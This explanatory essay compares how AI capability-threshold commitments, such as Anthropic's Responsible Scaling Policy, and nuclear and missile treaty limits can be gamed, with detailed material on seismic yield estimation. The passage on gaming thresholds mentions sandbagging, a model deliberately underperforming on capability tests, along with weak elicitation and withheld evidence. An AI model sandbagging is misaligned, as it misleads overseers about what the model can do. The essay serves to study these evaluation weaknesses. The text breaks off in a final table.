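# How capability-threshold commitments can be gamed, and what arms control verification teaches

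## What is a capability threshold, and why do treaties and AI developers use one?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, in a weapon or an AI model, at which a prohibition or duty applies. Arms control treaties have set such thresholds for decades, for example as a maximum yield for nuclear tests or a maximum range for missiles. AI developers adopted the idea in 2023, when the first of them made threshold-triggered commitments, which are promises to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model can do certain dangerous things. These commitments share a weakness with the treaties because someone has to establish that the weapon or model has reached the threshold, and the party best placed to know usually has the most to lose by admitting it. A party games a threshold when it escapes the prohibition or duty while keeping the capability.

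### One treaty limit, one AI commitment

In 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to conduct underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, from 31 March 1976. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, with a long protocol on how each side could check the other's tests.

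The AI commitment comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which sets out how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will manage catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic treats this threshold as met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier rate. Because progress compounds, if a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency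 of algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain, a doubled year needs an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

The two texts look nothing alike, but both come apart into the same four pieces.

| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Anthropic's automated-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that matters | Explosive power of the weapons a state can test | Speed at which AI improves because of AI |
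| Line drawn on it | 150 kilotons | Twice the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
| Way of measuring | Each side's remote monitoring; under the protocol, also instruments and inspectors at the test site | Anthropic's own judgement of observed and expected progress |
| What must follow | No test may exceed the line | Security, monitoring and alignment work, and Risk Reports open to outside review |

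Both quantities in the top row, explosive yield and the pace of AI progress, are proxies that parties measure because they cannot measure the danger itself. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, what mattered militarily was the link between the power of reliable, tested warheads and the ability to strike first. Two hostile governments could each estimate an explosion's yield in the same physical unit, but no agreed unit exists for the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall. Anthropic concedes in the RSP's changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

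As the bottom row also shows, most treaty limits forbid something, while most AI thresholds trigger a duty. This difference affects every comparison between the two fields. A 151-kiloton test breaks the treaty, whereas Anthropic breaks its commitment only if a model crosses the threshold and the company then fails to do what it promised. Developers expect to cross their thresholds. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

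AI thresholds most closely resemble the lower thresholds in the protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, rather than the treaty's ban on tests above 150 kilotons. If a state planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other side had the right to measure the explosion with its own equipment. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side had the right to inspect the site. A state could still test above these lower thresholds, but it gave up some secrecy, much as a developer that crosses an AI threshold has to spend time or money, or disclose information.

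### Why draw a line at all?

The alternative to a threshold is to judge each case as it comes. The superpowers could have promised to avoid "destabilising" tests, and AI companies could promise to release only models they consider safe.

A threshold makes obligations more predictable. Weapon designers know years ahead what they may test, and a developer knows which safeguards it will need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, emphasizes lead time. Protection against biological or cyber misuse can take long and costly preparation, so a company that waits until the model is finished starts too late. The same brief warns that safety decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. A company judging a finished model faces pressure from its launch date and competitors, and it would face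 less pressure if it settled the rule two years earlier. Rivals can also agree more easily before they know whose project the rule will restrict.

A threshold also makes violations easier to identify. If a state has promised to limit its tests to 150 kilotons and tests at 300, other states can point to a specific breach, whereas if it had promised only restraint, they could only disagree about whether the test was excessive.

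Thresholds also make commitments rigid, which developers have been reluctant to accept in full. Microsoft's framework uses qualitative thresholds on the ground that understanding of AI risk is still evolving. Anthropic no longer lists specific controls for future capability levels because it found such lists "overly rigid", and asks instead for a strong argument that risk is low. This flexibility may well be right for a technology that changes so quickly, but each move towards it loses some of the predictability and visibility that thresholds are meant to provide.

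A threshold also makes small differences matter. Under the protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the other side could use its own instruments to measure a test planned at 51 kilotons, but ordinarily not one planned at 49. Those subject to a threshold therefore gain by staying just below it, or by appearing to. Staying below is exactly what a ban is meant to achieve, but when the threshold triggers a check, it may mean that the check never happens. The protocol's negotiators plainly anticipated this. If a state held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests that year. If a state postponed a test above 50 kilotons into the next year after learning that the other side meant to measure it, the right to measure moved with the test. A state also could not get below the threshold by splitting one large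 explosion into several small ones, because explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second counted as a single test, with their yields added together.

Anthropic's policy is looser here. It requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, although the trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time.

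### What AI developers put in their frameworks

The RSP is one example of a frontier safety framework, the document in which an AI developer sets out its thresholds, tests and promised responses. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had written one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements.

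| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 |
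| Updating the policy | 12 |

The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some frameworks set several thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's, for instance, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development for one that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

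Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out the best performance a model can give on a test. It guards against underestimating what the model can do, yet it was the least common element in METR's count. Only seven of the twelve companies committed to it, though all twelve provided for changing their policies. The count shows where the written commitments were weak, but it doesn't cover what the companies did in practice, and several frameworks have changed since, Anthropic's most of all.

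### From voluntary promise to legal duty

For their first two years, little except reputation held developers to these documents. California added a legal obligation with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

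The statute lets the company decide where to set the threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and equips public bodies to check their claims. The law therefore constrains a company that ignores its framework more than one that writes an undemanding framework and follows it. Some published promises may also not be legally binding. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and handles legal requirements that exceed or differ from it in separate documents.

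New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, compares with California's. California may go further. In a press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom put forward recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing become mandatory. He had already signed two bills that prepare for these changes, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, and neither is a bill to slow AI development that the state's attorney general and a state senator have introduced, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

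The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address serious risks, including loss of human control. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Both the EU and California use training compute to help decide which models their rules cover. A Code of Practice adds detail to the EU's rules. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to create, implement and update a framework. They must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a further threshold to monitor.

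Signing the Code is optional, and providers may show compliance by other means. Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only formal harmonised standards do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for these models.

### How a party can game a threshold

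To show that a threshold has been crossed, someone needs a measured value, a definition to compare it with, and enough evidence to convince others. A party that wants to avoid that finding can influence any of the three.

A developer can get a low score from a capable model by making little effort to draw out its abilities during testing. A score can also be low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model does it unprompted or the developer arranges it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises testers to check whether a low score reflects real inability, since the model may instead have refused the questions or held back.

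Definitional drift is a change in what a threshold's words cover, through redrafting, reinterpretation or new technology. A party can cause it deliberately, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. In circumvention, a party deliberately gains what the limit's drafters meant to deny it while claiming to respect the wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty left room for this because it exempted explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union closed the gap with a companion treaty that set the same 150-kiloton limit for peaceful explosions. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, explains that they did so because the technology of a peaceful device is essentially the same as that of a weapon.

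A party can also dispute or withhold the evidence, and so defeat verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. The superpowers guarded against part of this by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring by satellite, seismometer or signal interception. Satellites cannot observe an AI company's research, so outsiders depend on what the company shows them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of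 the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a company with something to hide would offer the same explanation, and a reader of the public version cannot tell which is the case.

### Error, revision and bad faith

Many apparent cases of gaming are honest mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the RSP that listed its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold buffer between the model tested and the level of concern. The company judged the added risk minimal, and its decision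 to publish the lapses counts in its favour. Still, weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate a model, because they can miss an ability it has but can hardly draw out one it lacks. Honest mistakes in AI testing will therefore tend to favour the developer, so a run of low results doesn't show whether the developer acted in good faith.

Revisions are harder to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the automated-research threshold after readers pointed out that "doubling" could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. It chose progress, and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But progress is probably harder to double, since, as the RSP itself notes, doubling the inputs to research need not double its results. The edit could therefore be read as gaming, a way to quietly raise the threshold. The strongest evidence against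 that reading is that Anthropic declared the reworded threshold met seven months later.

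## How was the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests measured, and why was compliance disputed?

Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold because readers took "doubling" in two ways. The 150-kiloton limit was much less ambiguous, since American and Soviet scientists both defined a kiloton as a trillion calories of explosive energy. Yet through most of the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union was probably testing above the limit, while many American scientists, some of them at a nuclear weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet tests complied. The government and these scientists relied largely on the same kind of seismic record, but they disagreed about how to convert the height of a recorded wave into kilotons and what anyone could conclude given the remaining uncertainty.

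### A number chosen to suit the weapons

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a history sympathetic to a complete test ban, reports that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, half the final figure. In Moscow, Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure, after hearing from Washington overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150.

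A Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the treaty gave a different account. The ministries behind his delegation had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation set the idea aside, partly because such a complex scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. An American official later told him that the US military had first asked for 600 kilotons, and that Kissinger had brought the figure down to 200 and then to 150. The two accounts differ on how the limit was reached, but in both, the weapons establishments pushed the number up and nobody chose it based on what a seismometer could measure.

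Van der Vink and Paine consider limits of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons all easy to monitor from outside the testing country. They think 150 was chosen because it barely affected the US weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer hold them there. American officials presumed that the Soviet Union could still use Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where they thought it had tested explosions of up to about 3,000 kilotons.

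Advance notice of the treaty's start date, which gave the parties time to prepare for their obligations, also gave them time to finish tests that the treaty would forbid. The two governments delayed the start until 31 March 1976 so that they could negotiate the companion treaty on peaceful explosions, which left them almost two years to test at any size. The United States tested new warheads and bombs with yields two to seven times the coming limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the US weapons laboratories, told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

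The limit still had some effect on later warhead designs. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that the United States had to put older warhead designs on the MX and Trident II missiles because it could no longer test newer ones at full yield.

### Slight breaches and peaceful explosions

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a state that aims for 150 kilotons will sometimes overshoot. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, an understanding officials came to call the "whoops" clause. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it.

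The understanding did not quantify "slight". *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, acknowledged that a state could pass off a rare deliberate breach as a bad prediction of yield. The understanding was probably worth that risk, because without it an honest miscalculation could have wrecked the treaty, and a weapon designer would have learned little from one test slightly over the limit.

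The companion Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed on 28 May 1976, dealt with a much wider gap, explosions for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to store gas, stimulate oil fields and experiment with canal digging. The United States had set off its last peaceful explosion in 1973, so in practice the treaty restrained only the Soviet Union. It limited each explosion to 150 kilotons and any group of simultaneous explosions to a total of 1,500 kilotons. If a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers to check the yield of each explosion in it.

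The negotiators never found a technical way to tell a peaceful device from a weapon, so they classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and peaceful ones had to take place elsewhere. Both kinds had the same yield limit, so the label mattered much less. But when the United States proposed on-site measurement for weapon tests, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if the new rules covered only those tests, a state could avoid measurement by moving a test off the site and calling it peaceful. The two governments rewrote both treaties' verification rules together in 1990.

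### From seismic wave to kilotons

Seismic stations around the world can readily detect a 150-kiloton explosion and tell it from an earthquake, but judging its size is harder. The explosion compresses the surrounding rock, and the compression travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Seismologists call this a P wave, for "primary", because it usually reaches a station first.

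From the first few seconds of the record an analyst reads two quantities. One is *A*, the largest swing of the ground from peak to peak, in nanometres, after a correction for the instrument's magnification. The other is *T*, the duration of that swing's cycle in seconds. They give the P-wave magnitude, *m*:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

The term *C* corrects for the weakening of the wave with distance. Analysts average the result over many stations. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of one unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in *A*/*T*.

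The second equation connects magnitude with yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*) + bias correction

American scientists derived the constants *a* and *b* from explosions whose yields they knew, chiefly US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The government kept its own values secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a working version for large explosions in Nevada:

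log₁₀(*Y*) = 1.25*m* − 4.95

By this equation, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.70. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1976 reached a magnitude of 6.2, which by the same equation would mean a yield of about 630 kilotons.

That figure is far too high, because the rock under the two test sites differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that absorbs much less. The same bomb therefore produces a larger seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan, and analysts have to subtract the difference from a Soviet test's magnitude before using the Nevada equation.

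American officials had an early warning of this problem. In 1965 the United States exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island and announced its yield as 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula, applied to the explosion's P waves, gave an estimate of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced figure. Using Evernden and Marsh's slope, that difference corresponds to an error of 0.46 magnitude units.

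The correction for Alaska might not hold in Kazakhstan, so the Soviet sites needed their own estimate. Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst, obtained one by comparing P waves with Rayleigh waves. Rayleigh waves travel along the surface and mostly miss the hot rock deep below Nevada, so their size depends much less on the site. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. The two sets of yields agreed best with a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya. A separate method, based on how long P waves took to travel to and from the Semipalatinsk area, also gave 0.45.

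A few tenths of a unit may sound trivial. Applied to a magnitude of 6.2, Evernden and Marsh's equation gives these yields:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Each tenth of a unit of seismic magnitude changes the estimated yield by a third, so the choice of one geological constant could make the same signal look like either a flagrant or a marginal Soviet breach.

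### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, readings scatter. Analysts describe the scatter with an uncertainty factor. Dividing and multiplying the true yield by this factor gives the range that contains 95 percent of measurements. US officials estimated their factor at two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons would produce a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time. Over half of the readings would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

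Analysts can shrink this range by measuring the same explosion in several ways, provided that an error in one method tells them nothing about the error in another. If *n* methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*n*)

If each method has an uncertainty factor of *K* = 2, combining two methods lowers the factor to 1.6, and combining three lowers it to 1.5. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined three kinds of seismic measurement at the Nevada site. Their separate factors were 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and a weighted combination reduced the factor to 1.33. Officials continued to quote a factor of two, although most seismologists, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, expected about 1.5 to 1.6 for large explosions at the Soviet site even before anyone calibrated it.

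Suppose, though, that the factor of two was right, that all the error was random, and that a state secretly tested at 200 kilotons. In natural logarithms, the errors follow a normal distribution. A factor of two covers 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. The gap between 200 and 150 is ln(200/150), about 0.288, which is 0.81 of a standard deviation. The estimated yield of a single test would therefore be at or below 150 kilotons about 21 percent of the time.

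Few weapons programmes can rely on a single test. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of tests, so if it is 0.354 for the natural logarithm of one test's estimated yield, it is 0.354/√10, or about 0.112, for the average of ten. If a state ran ten tests at 200 kilotons, the average would be about 2.6 standard errors above the logarithm of the 150-kiloton limit. A state testing at exactly 150 kilotons would produce an average that high only about once in 200 tries. The state testing at 200 kilotons would also have about a three in four chance of at least one estimate above 300 kilotons, twice the legal yield.

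If an honest state tests up to the limit, as both superpowers had strong reasons to do, about half its tests will be measured above it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. So a reading within the range of uncertainty isn't evidence that a state has cheated, though a state can't safely cheat within that range either.

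In 1987, Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300. This is close to a textbook definition of the uncertainty factor, but a senator could easily have taken it to mean that 300-kiloton tests would routinely pass. A 300-kiloton test has a one in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and the chance that three in a row would all do so is one in 64,000.

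A country alleging a violation also has to allow for scatter in the yield estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a reading of 160 kilotons to a radar reading of 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, for which police don't write a ticket. By the same standard, only a calculated yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would justify concluding that a violation was likely. This leaves a band just above the limit in which a single breach would go unproved. The agency advised choosing a limit so that no especially valuable tests fall within that band, which is a simple form of safety margin.

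### Errors that do not average out

This arithmetic covers only random error, which makes some readings too high and others too low. An error in the geological correction shifts every reading from a test site in the same direction, because the waves from every test there pass through the same rock.

If the right correction is 0.45 but analysts subtract only 0.20, each estimate comes out at about 2.05 times the true yield. The estimates for ten compliant tests at 150 kilotons would average about 308 kilotons, or 6.4 standard errors above the limit, which would look like much stronger evidence of cheating than the real violation at 200 kilotons. More tests would only make the false result look more certain. Weak elicitation in AI testing causes a similar error, because repeating a test with the same poor prompts gives a steadier score that is still too low.

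The remedy is calibration, which means recording the waves from an explosion whose yield is known by other means. The treaty's original protocol required each side to hand over data, including yields, for two tests in every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after the treaty was ratified. The Senate held back from ratifying it, with several senators worried that the United States couldn't measure Soviet yields well enough. As a result, the exchange that would have improved those measurements did not happen until June 1988. The Heritage Foundation reasonably objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many experts doubted the value of data that nobody could check.

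A wrong correction can also help a state cheat. If the analysts subtract too much, they will underestimate the yield of every test, and a state that knows this can exceed the limit unnoticed. This possibility explains much of what the US government did next.

### The charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended one about half the size that the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the adopted value at 0.2, against evidence for at least 0.40, and say that the government never gave its reasons. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted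 to be relatively sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That aim is defensible for an alarm system, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because it makes compliant tests near the limit look like breaches.

The accusation followed all the same. The Reagan administration repeatedly reported to Congress that Soviet testing included "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit.

The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had broken the limit, using a comparison that did not depend on knowing the correction. Seismic waves from two tests at the same site are distorted in the same way, so an analyst can compare the tests even if neither yield is certain. After 1978, it argued, Soviet tests in Kazakhstan were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. If the later ones were legal,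 the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at less than half the limit, which the Foundation found incredible given Moscow's record on other treaties. It also argued that the Soviet Union had a motive to break the limit, because it was introducing new missiles with warheads far above 150 kilotons and was unlikely to deploy them untested. The Foundation saw the 1977 correction as a political favour that had cut the estimates roughly in half just when they showed a breach. It conceded, though, that nobody could prove a violation by purely scientific means.

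Yields at Semipalatinsk did rise. Evernden and Marsh's own data show the largest magnitudes there climbing from 5.8 to 6.2, which by their equation means a threefold increase in yield. But the ratio between two tests does not show how large either one was. The charge that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit also assumed that it had tested up to the limit from the start, and the Office of Technology Assessment gave reasons to doubt this. The site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may later have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

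Evernden and Marsh also answered the argument from motive. They pointed to five explosions at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 with magnitudes of 6.4 to 6.5. A correction of 0.35 makes these 400 to 500 kilotons, which fits the 300 to 600 kilotons that US intelligence attributed to the new Soviet warheads on other evidence. The government's correction of 0.2 makes them 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union, like the United States, had probably tested its large designs before the deadline.

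The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, with a low correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when analysts used the same method. It also published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. Using published P-wave magnitudes and a correction of 0.35, they found yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface-wave data where available lowered the average to 150.

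Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected a small error in the rock properties or the equation to explain the excess, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain nothing by testing at 175 instead of 150. The latter is an argument from motive, like the Heritage Foundation's, and is weaker evidence than their seismology. Their yield estimates are consistent with a few modest breaches, but not with a programme of tests at 300 kilotons. Later calculations put the largest explosion ever at the Kazakh site in question at 193 kilotons, and it took place in July 1973, before the limit existed.

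These critics were not wholly independent of one another. Gregory van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study before he wrote his history with Christopher Paine, and Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel. Livermore's view is therefore stronger evidence than another seismologist's would be. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had no interest in helping the case for tighter limits, yet in its statistical studies it found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton ceiling.

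Both sides questioned tests that seemed too large. By the Soviet diplomat's count, the United States sent Moscow 13 formal queries between 1976 and 1985, and the Soviet Union sent Washington eight. He attributed many of them to differences in geology and recalled that the two sides handled them quietly.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan's answer to the uncertainty was to measure on site. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up as it spreads, and a recorder at the surface tracks the shortening. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. For a brief interval, in most of the rocks that American scientists had tested in, one formula describes its radius:

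*R* = 6.29 × *W*^(1/3) × (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475

Here *R* is the radius in metres, *W* the yield in kilotons and *t* the time in milliseconds. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, while the shock wave's radius grows from 11 to 24 metres.

The method doesn't rely on signals that have travelled a long way through the Earth, but it is very sensitive to errors in measuring distance. The yield *W* rises with nearly the sixth power of the distance *R*, so at about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the position of a cable hundreds of metres underground shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the record analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one stretch gave an average of 110 kilotons and a slightly shorter one gave 60. Analysts knew which to trust because they had tested in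 granite before.

The Reagan administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX at Soviet sites, based on four trials in Nevada. The claim applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock, which officials often didn't mention in public. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could also reach 1.3 once the Soviet site had been calibrated, without requiring foreigners at every large test. It also noted that the US government had tightened its accuracy standard. In 1974 the government had accepted a factor of two, or about 2.5 by the stricter convention used later. By the late 1980s it treated 1.3 as the acceptable level, apparently because CORRTEX, its preferred method, could achieve it.

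Van der Vink and Paine think that the preference for CORRTEX was political. CORRTEX works only where a state announces a test and lets the other side drill beside it, so it is useless for policing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded these limitations "as virtues", since time spent on CORRTEX was time not spent on banning tests altogether. This is good evidence about some officials' motives, but it doesn't make on-site measurement a bad idea, because a measurement taken beside the bomb could calibrate the seismic method without relying on Soviet honesty.

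The two governments tested the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one explosion at each side's test site. In August, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure the American explosion. It gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, but the State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of remote measurement that American officials had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. The Soviet explosion followed in September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated its yield at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using calibration curves that predated the experiment.

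Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side's work on the experiment, said in 2005 that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons. The Soviet diplomat added that the Americans were very upset about it and asked their guests to keep quiet. Both 140 and 180 kilotons are within a factor of 1.3 of the CORRTEX reading, so even a cable beside the bomb could not show whether this test exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. If Mikhailov was right, the whoops clause might still have covered the test.

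American officials were right not to treat a reading of 163 kilotons as proof of a violation, but they had been slower to apply the same reasoning to Soviet tests. In June 1988, two months before the Nevada explosion, the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations likely and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Both treaties entered into force that December.

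## How did states get around limits on missile range?

Unlike a nuclear explosion, which has one yield even if nobody can measure it exactly, a missile has many possible ranges, depending on its payload, how much fuel it burns and the path it takes. A state that accepts a limit on range can therefore choose the length of its test flights without changing what the missile could do in a war.

### Which range counts?

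A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts, much like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it lands at a distance

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

Here *v* is the missile's speed when the engine stops, *θ* is the angle at which it is then climbing, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Range rises with the square of speed, so by this equation a missile needs only 41 percent more speed to fly twice as far. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi engineers lightened the payload of the Soviet Scud-B missile and gave it more propellant. The Scud-B flew about 300 kilometres and the modified missile, the Al Hussein, about 600, according to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), a review by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectors who later policed Iraq's missiles.

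Launch angle also affects how far a missile flies. Range is greatest at 45 degrees and 6 percent shorter at 55 degrees. A missile that can reach 160 kilometres would therefore land at 150 if launched at 55 degrees, and the tester could truthfully report that distance.

A cruise missile is like a small pilotless aircraft, with wings and an engine that runs throughout the flight. It can turn, circle or come down with fuel left. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* points out that a cruise missile's range also varies with altitude and route, so one flight seldom gives outsiders enough data to estimate the maximum. Analysts also need to know the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

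A limit on range therefore has to specify which range counts. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and eliminated more than 2,600 of them. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The treaty defines range one way for new cruise missiles and another way for new ballistic missiles (Reagan Library, 1987). The UN's rules for Iraq and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, have their own definitions.

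| Rule | Line | Range that counts |
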